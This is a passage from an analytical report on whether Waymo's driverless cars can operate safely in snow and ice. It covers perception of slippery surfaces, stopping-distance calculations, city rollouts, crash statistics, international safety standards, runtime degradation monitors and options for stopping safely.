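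Both reports confirm what equipment the cars carry, but not how well it works. A useful test would measure the fraction of time each sensor is blocked at a given speed and snowfall rate.

### Recognising slush and ice

Waymo says that its perception models can distinguish snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and that the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking to match. The car needs this information to choose a safe speed, and a detector that only draws boxes around cars and people does not provide it.

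Suppose a car reacts in 0.5 seconds and can brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road, 2 m/s² on packed snow and 1 m/s² on ice. The stopping-distance formula used for Tesla's cars in fog then gives these results:

| Surface | Distance to stop from 50 km/h | Speed from which the car stops within 23 m |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 23 m | 50 km/h |
| Packed snow | 55 m | 31 km/h |
| Ice | 103 m | 23 km/h |

A car that mistakes ice for packed snow and drives at 31 km/h needs 42 m to stop, instead of the 23 m it would need on packed snow. Mistaking snow for ice only makes the ride slower. Waymo's post gives no accuracy figure for surface recognition, and a single figure would not distinguish between these two errors.

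Waymo says the car relies on what it "feels" as well as what it sees. Wheel slip is good evidence of ice, but the car can measure slip only once it is on the ice. Cameras and lidar can scan the road ahead, but a thin layer of clear ice may look like a wet road. Waymo's cars also share information about road conditions with the rest of the fleet in the same city, which can warn later cars about an icy bridge but can't help the first car to reach it.

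### Closed courses and simulation

On closed courses, Waymo makes its cars lose traction on ice. Engineers can repeat a skid there many times without endangering anyone. Waymo also tests its hardware in a snow chamber.

Waymo continues its simulations through the summer and uses them to cover events too rare to wait for. Its example is the snowfall in New Orleans in the winter of 2024–25, which it calls a once-in-100-years event. Robotaxi services need some preparation for snow even in warm cities.

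A winter simulator has to reproduce both how snow looks and how tyres behave on it. The VISTA simulator used in the Israeli experiments reproduced only the look, so its snowy roads were not slippery. SegFormer scored 19 points lower on artificial snow than on the real snow images in ACDC, so a realistic look is also hard to achieve. Waymo has enough real snow recordings to check its simulator against them, but it does not report such a comparison in its post.

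### From test drives to public rides

Waymo opens service in a city in stages. The car first drives itself with a specialist at the wheel. It then drives with nobody at the wheel, carrying only employees at first and later the public. Outsiders have seen this part of the programme firsthand.

Waymo began testing in Denver and collecting 3D data of the city's streets in September 2025, according to *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026). On 8 July 2026, Waymo announced that its cars there would soon drive without a specialist. Chuang reports that by late August, dozens of them had been carrying employees for more than a month and often drove with nobody inside. The public service that followed covers 60 square miles, and Waymo is gradually admitting people from its waiting list, according to Prentzel.

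These dates show that the cars had a specialist on board throughout Denver's winter of 2025–26, and that all the driverless testing before the public launch took place in summer. The winter may also have been mild. *Reader: Waymo didn't get a real winter to test drive* (Mitchell, 2026) collects comments from Denver residents, some of whom doubted that the cars could handle snow. These comments are weak evidence about the weather, but Waymo could address the concern by publishing how many miles its cars drove in snow in the city.

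Detroit may provide the test that Denver lacked. Kast and Grainer (2026) report in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* that Waymo began driving there without anyone at the wheel in early October. It was still testing a month later, according to WJR's *Tesla Cybercabs Join Waymo in Detroit’s Robotaxi Race* (2026). If public rides start only after the winter, Waymo will have operated driverless cars in Michigan snow before it carries paying passengers through it.

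| Place | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Denver | driverless rides for a growing group of the public |
| Detroit | driverless testing |
| Toronto | service announced |
| Minneapolis, Chicago, Boston, New York | on Waymo's June 2026 list of current and future cities |

Prentzel reports that Waymo plans to add 20 more cities but has not released a schedule. Waymo says it is "coming" to Toronto. In Canada, it faces legal obstacles as well as weather. British Columbia, for example, does not allow fully driverless cars, according to Gordon.

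On 18 November, Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets after two traffic incidents led California regulators to intervene (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). While it lasts, the suspension keeps the cars off the roads where they would skid at the highest speed.

### Pauses for storms

Every driving system has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to work. Waymo says it uses local conditions to set guidelines for when its cars may operate, but it does not state in its 2025 post how much snow or ice would stop them. Waymo's behaviour in storms gives some idea of how it makes these decisions.

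*Robotaxis are all over Atlanta*, published by the Atlanta Journal-Constitution on Friday 23 January 2026, reports a forecast of up to an inch of ice in the city from Saturday. The governor had declared an emergency, and officials asked all drivers to stay off the roads after Saturday evening. As of Friday afternoon, Waymo had not changed its service but said it would "adjust our operations accordingly".

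Waymo's published data isn't enough to determine how well its cars cope with a storm like this. Its downloadable crash list gives the day and place of each crash, so anyone can count the crashes on icy days. But Waymo breaks down its published mileage by area, not by day or weather, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for those days.

In May 2026, an empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater during a downpour in Atlanta, and at least one other Waymo car had trouble in the same storm. Waymo then paused service in Atlanta and, ahead of further storms, in Texas, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). Seven months earlier, Waymo had written that its system "successfully navigates rain". The car in Atlanta evidently did not avoid floodwater, though the claim may be true of ordinary rain.

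Waymo has since paused its service before a storm arrived, stopping rides in the San Francisco Bay Area on 23 November because of the forecast for Thanksgiving week (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Pausing early is sensible, but it depends on the forecast. In the Brno recordings, freezing rain blinded the cameras within minutes, which would leave little time to get a whole fleet off the road.

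Waymo's cars can request help from a human agent in unusual situations. A snowstorm also affects all the cars in a city at once, so many of them could request help at the same time. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars were stranded and added to the gridlock, according to AJC. In a snowstorm, stranded cars could also block snowploughs.

### Where Waymo drove its 271 million miles

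The strongest evidence for Waymo's safety is its comparison with human drivers. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The table shows where it drove them, with the number of crashes per million miles in which anyone was reported injured:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
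| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in about 182 injury crashes, regardless of fault, compared with about 1,023 expected over the same distance at the human rate. The human rate includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%.

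An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general result. It analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures for Austin look much better, but they include later miles and count only crashes with injuries.

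Waymo's comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million Waymo miles, is not evidence about snow. Waymo explains that the cities in its analysis do not have "appreciable snow fall", so neither its own data nor the human data include it. The January ice storm in Atlanta could be a small exception, but Waymo drove an average of roughly 24,000 miles a day there, so even two full days of service on ice would be less than 0.02% of the total. The total excludes the test drives in Denver and Detroit with a specialist at the wheel. The comparison also leaves out freeways.

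The 82% reduction might not hold even in another warm city, because it varies from 65% to 90% across the five cities. Most of that variation comes from differences in the human crash rate, which is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

Some of Waymo's advantages over human drivers should remain in snow. Its software does not drink, text or get tired, and Waymo designs it to obey the speed limit. These differences probably largely explain why it had 2 injury crashes involving no other road user, against an expected 72. But a sober, attentive driver can still slide off an icy road, so Waymo's record on these crashes could be worse in Denver.

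Rear-end collisions are a further concern. Waymo had 88 with injuries, nearly half of its total and only 48% fewer than expected. Its cars can't always keep human drivers from following too closely. On a slippery road, those drivers need much more distance to stop, so a robotaxi that brakes cautiously for something it can't identify may be hit more often.

Pauses in service also complicate the comparison, because they remove dangerous miles from Waymo's record but not from the human one. The effect is probably tiny in the present data. If people did 1% of their driving in severe storms and crashed at three times the usual rate there, the human average would rise by only 2%. It could matter more in a snowy city. If people drove 10% of their miles in snow at twice the usual risk, a robotaxi service that stopped whenever it snowed would show 9% fewer crashes than human drivers without being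 any safer on dry roads.

Waymo also argues, less directly, that good results after deployment build confidence in the process it uses to decide that its cars are ready, including for new areas. This is reasonable for a move from Phoenix to Las Vegas. For snow, Waymo has to use the same process to judge a condition in which it has almost no driverless crash data, and the flooded street in Atlanta shows that the process can miss a weather hazard.

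### Problems that outside experts still see

In *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?*, Hughes (2026) cites experts who say that sensors struggle in snow and that objects are hard to detect once snow covers them. The experts consider these problems solvable but expect Waymo to need more training data and time.

The K-Radar results support the call for more data, because detectors trained only in fair weather missed most cars in light snow. Perception systems with radar therefore still need winter training. In the northern Michigan recordings, parked cars covered in snow returned more laser points and lidar detectors found them more easily, but nobody has shown the same for pedestrians in snow-covered coats, or for low walls and fire hydrants buried in snow.

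According to WJR, Detroit News car columnist Henry Payne thinks Michigan's changing weather will help show how well Waymo's and Tesla's systems perform outside warm climates. Such weather is demanding because a street may be wet in the morning, snow-covered by noon and icy at night.

Hidden lane markings may be less of a problem for Waymo than for the lane detectors that failed on simulated snowy roads. Waymo can presumably use the 3D data it collects before starting service in a city to locate the lanes under the snow. But human drivers can't see the markings either and tend to follow the tracks of earlier cars, which may run between two lanes. A robotaxi that keeps exactly to its mapped lane could come too close to an oncoming car.

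Snowbanks, which Waymo lists among the challenges, can leave less usable road than the map shows. A street 10 m wide with a row of 2 m wide parked cars on each side has 6 m left for two lanes. If ploughs leave a 1 m wide bank along each kerb, people park further out and only 4 m remain. Two cars can then no longer pass each other safely, so drivers have to take turns. Waymo says its cars learn from the behaviour of other road users and adapt to blocked roads. On a street like this, they would also have to recognise when an oncoming driver is waiting for them to go first.

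## From test results to a decision to deploy

US rules mainly leave manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, as the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports (2026) points out. NHTSA steps in later if it suspects a defect, as it did with Tesla. The European Union requires an authority's approval first. Under either system, someone has to judge from test results whether a car is safe enough. The usual way is a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market.

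A robustness result supports one step of a safety argument. A company that claims its car avoids pedestrians in light snow has to show that the perception model detects them early enough, that the car can then brake in time, and that the car can detect when conditions become too bad for either. A detection score from a snow dataset is evidence for only part of the first step.

### The operational design domain

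The claim also needs a definition of "light snow" as part of describing the car's operational design domain, the conditions the car is designed for. Under the engineering standard SAE J3016, these conditions include weather, place, time of day, and features of the road and traffic. The European Commission's draft rules (2021) give visibility in fog, rainfall, and snow and ice as examples of limits a manufacturer might state.

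A company can exclude snow from the car's operating domain. The car then needs to handle snow only well enough to end a trip safely if it starts snowing on the way.

People describe the domain in words, but a perception model receives pixels and laser points. Abrecht and colleagues stress that a verbal description can never fully specify these inputs. Two drives in the same domain can still give a model very different inputs. For example, "daylight, dry road, no rain or snow" covers both the summer and the fall drives at Michigan State, but the camera detector lost about 9 points between the two. Seasonal tests are therefore useful for setting the limits of a domain as well as for checking performance within them.

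### What the standards ask about weather

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. Engineers applying it trace the chain of causes behind each hazard. In winter, the triggering condition might be a snow-covered street, which exposes a weakness in a model trained without images of white roads. The model labels the sidewalk as road, and the car may then drive onto it. The standard also requires evidence that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and monitoring of vehicles in use to check the risk estimate. Corruption benchmarks and winter datasets can reveal previously unknown hazards, but they can't show that no unknown hazards remain.

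ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to extend this approach to trained models. One of its topics is whether the training and test data cover the conditions of use. A "PAS" is a provisional specification, which normally lapses after three years unless ISO renews it or turns it into a full standard. UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles that no human supervises, requires a safety case to address bad weather and degraded sensors, among other topics, but sets no pass mark for either.

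The main change in 2026 came on 24 June, when the United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved two regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for such systems. They have largely the same technical content but fall under different treaties. Countries that signed one treaty are expected to bring Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. UN Regulation No. 185, under the other treaty, would let an approval in one country count in others, but it is not yet in force. According to a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object by the end of January 2027.

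| Document | Relevant requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | find conditions that cause hazards without a fault | published 2022, voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | show that data for trained models cover the conditions of use | published 2024, voluntary |
| UL 4600 | address weather and degraded sensors in the safety case | third edition 2023, voluntary |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | state the weather and light in which safe operation is validated | adopted; needs national laws |
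| UN Regulation No. 185 | largely the same | awaiting the end of the objection period |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | control hazards from fog, rain, sunlight and missed detections | in force, amended since 2022 |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | reach a minimal-risk state if a driver doesn't take over | applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 |

Under the UN rules, an automated system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in the UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, write a safety case, and keep monitoring their vehicles after launch, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. They must also define the weather and lighting in which they have validated safe operation, according to a description of the draft by AAMVA, the association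 of North American licensing authorities.

The rules do not include a standard snow test with a minimum score. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This makes sense because manufacturers could train their systems for a fixed test, just as a detector can be trained on a benchmark's corruptions. But the result then depends on how critically someone reads the safety case. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment the safety case could become "a documentation exercise", and asks how regulators will measure equivalence to a human driver. In its December 2024 survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another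 20% supported it somewhat.

Some of the details that matter most for winter are still undecided. The UN working group has listed the description of operational design domains for a second phase of work, which runs until 2029. Japan has asked the group to consider end-to-end systems, whose errors are hard to trace to a cause (GlobalAutoRegs lists both proposals). Canada asked in a public consultation whether its driving conditions pose risks that the framework does not cover, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

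### Why an AP score is not a risk estimate

Safety engineers usually define risk as exposure times severity, meaning how often something happens and how much harm it does. For a car that drives in several kinds of weather w, this becomes

risk per mile = Σ_w e_w · m_w · c_w · h_w,

where e_w is the share of miles driven in that weather, m_w the number of dangerous perception errors per mile, c_w the chance that such an error leads to a crash, and h_w the average harm. A detection score is related only to m_w, and only loosely.

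Recall and average precision (AP) don't account for how close a pedestrian is to the car. Suppose a test set has 100 pedestrians, 20 of them close. One detector misses 20 of the distant pedestrians and another misses all 20 of the close ones. If neither gives false alarms, both have a recall of 80% and an AP of 80. Similarly, standard training losses don't reflect that labelling a person as road is far more dangerous than labelling a bus as a truck, an example from Abrecht and colleagues.

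AP also treats every frame as a separate picture, so it doesn't measure whether a detector misses the same person in frame after frame. If a detector runs at 10 frames a second, finds pedestrians 90% of the time, and its misses are random from frame to frame, the chance of it missing one person for a full second is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A detector that misses the same tenth of people in every frame, such as those in white coats against snow, could have the same AP, but its chance of missing a person for a full second is one in ten.

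Random misses do harm in another way, because tracking software often waits for several detections in a row before it trusts an object. If it needs k in a row and the detector finds the object in a share p of frames, the average wait is

frames = (1 − p^k) / ((1 − p) · p^k).

With k = 3, the wait is about 4 frames at p = 0.9 and 14 frames at p = 0.5. At 10 frames a second, a detector that degrades this much adds a second to the wait, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m.

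The score also doesn't measure how the car will drive. In the simulator comparison by Lambertenghi and colleagues, impulse noise ruined the pixel labels but barely affected driving, while snow did the opposite. Similarly, Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* that studies of deliberate attacks rarely establish whether a fooled perception model makes the car do anything dangerous.

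### Snow demands earlier detection

Snow also raises c_w, the chance that an error leads to a crash, because the car needs more room to stop. With tyre friction in place of a fixed deceleration, the braking part of the earlier stopping-distance formula becomes

d = v² / (2μg),

where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g = 9.81 m/s². At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), this gives 14 m on a dry road with μ = 0.7 and 49 m on packed snow with μ = 0.2. The car also moves while its software reacts:

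| From 50 km/h | Dry road | Packed snow |
|---|---|---|
| Braking only | 14 m | 49 m |
| With a reaction time of 0.5 s | 21 m | 56 m |
| With another second to confirm the object | 35 m | 70 m |

On snow, the car therefore has to detect a pedestrian at 56 m instead of 21 m. With the camera from the motion-blur example, a person half a metre wide spans 48 pixels at 21 m but only 18 at 56 m, so the image of the person covers about a seventh of the area. Fog, falling snow and noise also hide distant figures most easily.

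If the car detects the pedestrian at 21 m, it can stop in time on a dry road, but on a slippery road it is still moving at about 42 km/h when it reaches them. Slowing to 29 km/h beforehand would let it stop in time. This solves the problem better than any likely improvement in the detector, provided the car recognises that the road is slippery.

### How many snowy miles would be enough

One could skip these steps and count crashes instead. Suppose fatal crashes occur at random at a rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

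P = e^(−λn).

The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. This is the bound already applied to Tesla's robotaxi miles. To show that the rate is below one per 100 million miles, roughly the level of US drivers, a fleet must drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. One fatal crash raises the bound to 4.7/n and the requirement to about 470 million miles.

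For a claim about snow, all of these miles must be driven in snow. If 2% of the fleet's driving is in snow, it must drive 300 million / 0.02 = 15 billion miles in total, about 55 times the driverless distance that Waymo had reported by June 2026. The calculation assumes that the cars stay the same, but companies would update their software many times over that distance. If an update changes how the car perceives snow, the earlier miles are weaker evidence about the new version.

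Less severe crashes are more common, so estimating their rate takes fewer miles. Waymo's comparison gives a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which can serve as a rough benchmark. An automated car whose true rate is half that would have about six injury crashes in 3.2 million snowy miles, which gives an upper bound of 3.7 per million, just below the benchmark. If 2% of miles are snowy, the car would have to drive 160 million miles in total. Some companies can drive that far, but a low rate of minor injuries doesn't necessarily mean a low rate of deaths.

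Near misses are even more frequent. In October 2026, the European Commission showed the UN working group the results of a test of such warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a study of human drivers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is promising, but a car usually measures such distances with its own sensors. If it never detects a pedestrian in the snow, it records no near miss. Counts of near misses in bad weather therefore need an independent check, for example by people reviewing a sample of the recordings.

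None of these methods can provide the evidence about fatal crashes in snow before a company starts driving in those conditions. The decision to deploy has to rest on the argument in the safety case, limits such as lower speeds, and a gradual start that would reveal mistakes early.

### How human drivers do in snow

The original text of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. A company that wants its cars to drive in snow should therefore compare them with human drivers in snow.

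Snow makes human driving more dangerous, but studies disagree about how much. *Effects of Adverse Weather on Traffic Crashes* (Qiu and Nixon, 2008) combined earlier research and found that snow raised the crash rate by 84% and the injury rate by 75%. *Effects of winter precipitation on automobile collisions, injuries, and fatalities in the United States* (Black and Mote, 2015) found smaller increases in 13 US cities, 19% for crashes and 13% for injuries. Freezing rain and sleet were not significantly worse than snow. Studies like these compare periods of bad weather with dry ones, so they don't measure the risk of a mile driven on ice, which may be much higher.

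*Effects of Snowfalls on Motor Vehicle Collisions, Injuries, and Fatalities* (Eisenberg and Warner, 2005) found that snowy days had 45% more crashes with only property damage than dry days and 23% more with non-fatal injuries, but 7% fewer fatal crashes. People probably drive more slowly in snow, and some stay at home. The first snowy day of the winter was deadlier than later ones, so drivers seem to need time to readjust.

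If snow raised the human injury-crash rate in Waymo's comparison by 75%, to 6.6 per million miles, the rate for Waymo's cars could grow almost tenfold before it exceeded the human rate. Nobody outside the company knows whether snow would raise it that much. A tenfold increase is conceivable, because the lidar networks on the Estonian rally track needed 11 times as many takeovers per kilometre in snow, although those were small research models.

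The average driver is also an easier standard than the one in the UN rules, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The Department for Transport proposes the careful and competent driver as the standard for Great Britain. It cites Waymo's record as a sign that current automated vehicles do better than average drivers, but cautions that results may differ in the UK. They may differ most in winter, which Waymo's record doesn't cover. There are also no statistics on how often careful drivers crash on snowy roads.

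### Detecting unfamiliar or degraded input

A car has to detect when it leaves its operational design domain. A runtime monitor is software that checks, during driving, whether the perception model's input or output can still be trusted. Some monitors measure only image quality, such as sharpness, contrast or the share of the lens covered by dirt, so they don't flag a sharp image of a snowy street.

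To catch that case, a monitor can compare the input with the training data. It stores the mean m and the covariance S of the model's internal features on the training images, and calculates for each new image with features z

D² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m).

With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the brightness of the road surface averaged 0.35 in training with a standard deviation of 0.08, a snowy road at 0.85 would be more than 6 standard deviations away. A stretch of new, pale concrete at 0.65 would be almost 4 away, but the car might handle it well, so a large D doesn't always mean the road is dangerous.

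The model's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. The usual confidence values are calculated as if every object belonged to one of the known classes, so Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading them as the probability that the model is correct. They add that confidence becomes less reliable on data unlike the training data, which is when reliable values matter most. Cross-checking sensors avoids some of these problems. If radar tracks a vehicle ahead and the camera model reports an empty road, one of them is wrong, whatever their confidence. The check fails if the weather has degraded both sensors.

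The Tesla example showed how a stricter threshold trades false alarms for missed ones. The right balance depends on what the car does in response. Let p be the probability that the input is dangerously degraded, C_miss the cost of carrying on when it is, and C_false the cost of reacting when it isn't. Reacting is worthwhile when p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_false, that is, when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

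If a miss causes 100 units of harm and slowing down needlessly causes 1, the car should slow down once the probability of a miss, p, exceeds 1%. If an unnecessary stop in a traffic lane causes 20 units, the car should stop only when p exceeds 17%. A single alarm threshold is therefore a poor design. With a graded response, the car can start with mild measures on weak evidence. If the monitor averages over one second of images, it raises fewer false alarms, but at 50 km/h the car travels another 14 m before it reacts.

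### Slowing down, handing over or stopping

European rules allow graded responses. The European Commission lists lower speed limits, remote intervention and a stop among the ways a system may respond to bad weather or the edge of its domain. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the software supplier AUTOCRYPT, the UN rules separate features that rely on a person to take over from those that don't. If that person doesn't respond, the car has to bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", normally a stop.

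Handing control to a person works only if they have time to understand the situation. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group want the UN rules to state clearly that a car must stop safely by itself when there is too little time, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In sudden fog or blowing snow, there may usually be too little time. A remote helper also sees the road through the same obscured cameras.

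Stopping is dangerous too if other drivers can't see the car or can't stop in time. Suppose an automated car stops in its lane on a snowy country road where visibility is 100 m. A driver who approaches at 80 km/h, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at μ = 0.2 needs 159 m to stop, so they hit the car at about 55 km/h. On a dry road, the same driver would need only 69 m and would stop in time. If the automated car instead keeps moving at 20 km/h, the driver behind only has to slow to that speed, which closes the gap by 96 m and just avoids a collision.

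At 20 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second, the automated car can stop within 11 m on packed snow. If its perception is still reliable out to 15 or 20 m, driving slowly to the next side road or parking area is therefore safer in this example than stopping at once. The car can't do this if its sensors are completely covered, which is a reason to act on the first signs of degradation, while it can still reach a safer place to stop.

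The UN rules don't yet specify how to judge that choice. Canada has proposed listing the lane, the shoulder and a parking spot as examples of where a car may stop. In July 2026, the group drafting the official guidance postponed deciding what should happen when the chosen place contributes to a collision before the car has moved on, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN forum is due to vote on the guidance in March 2027.
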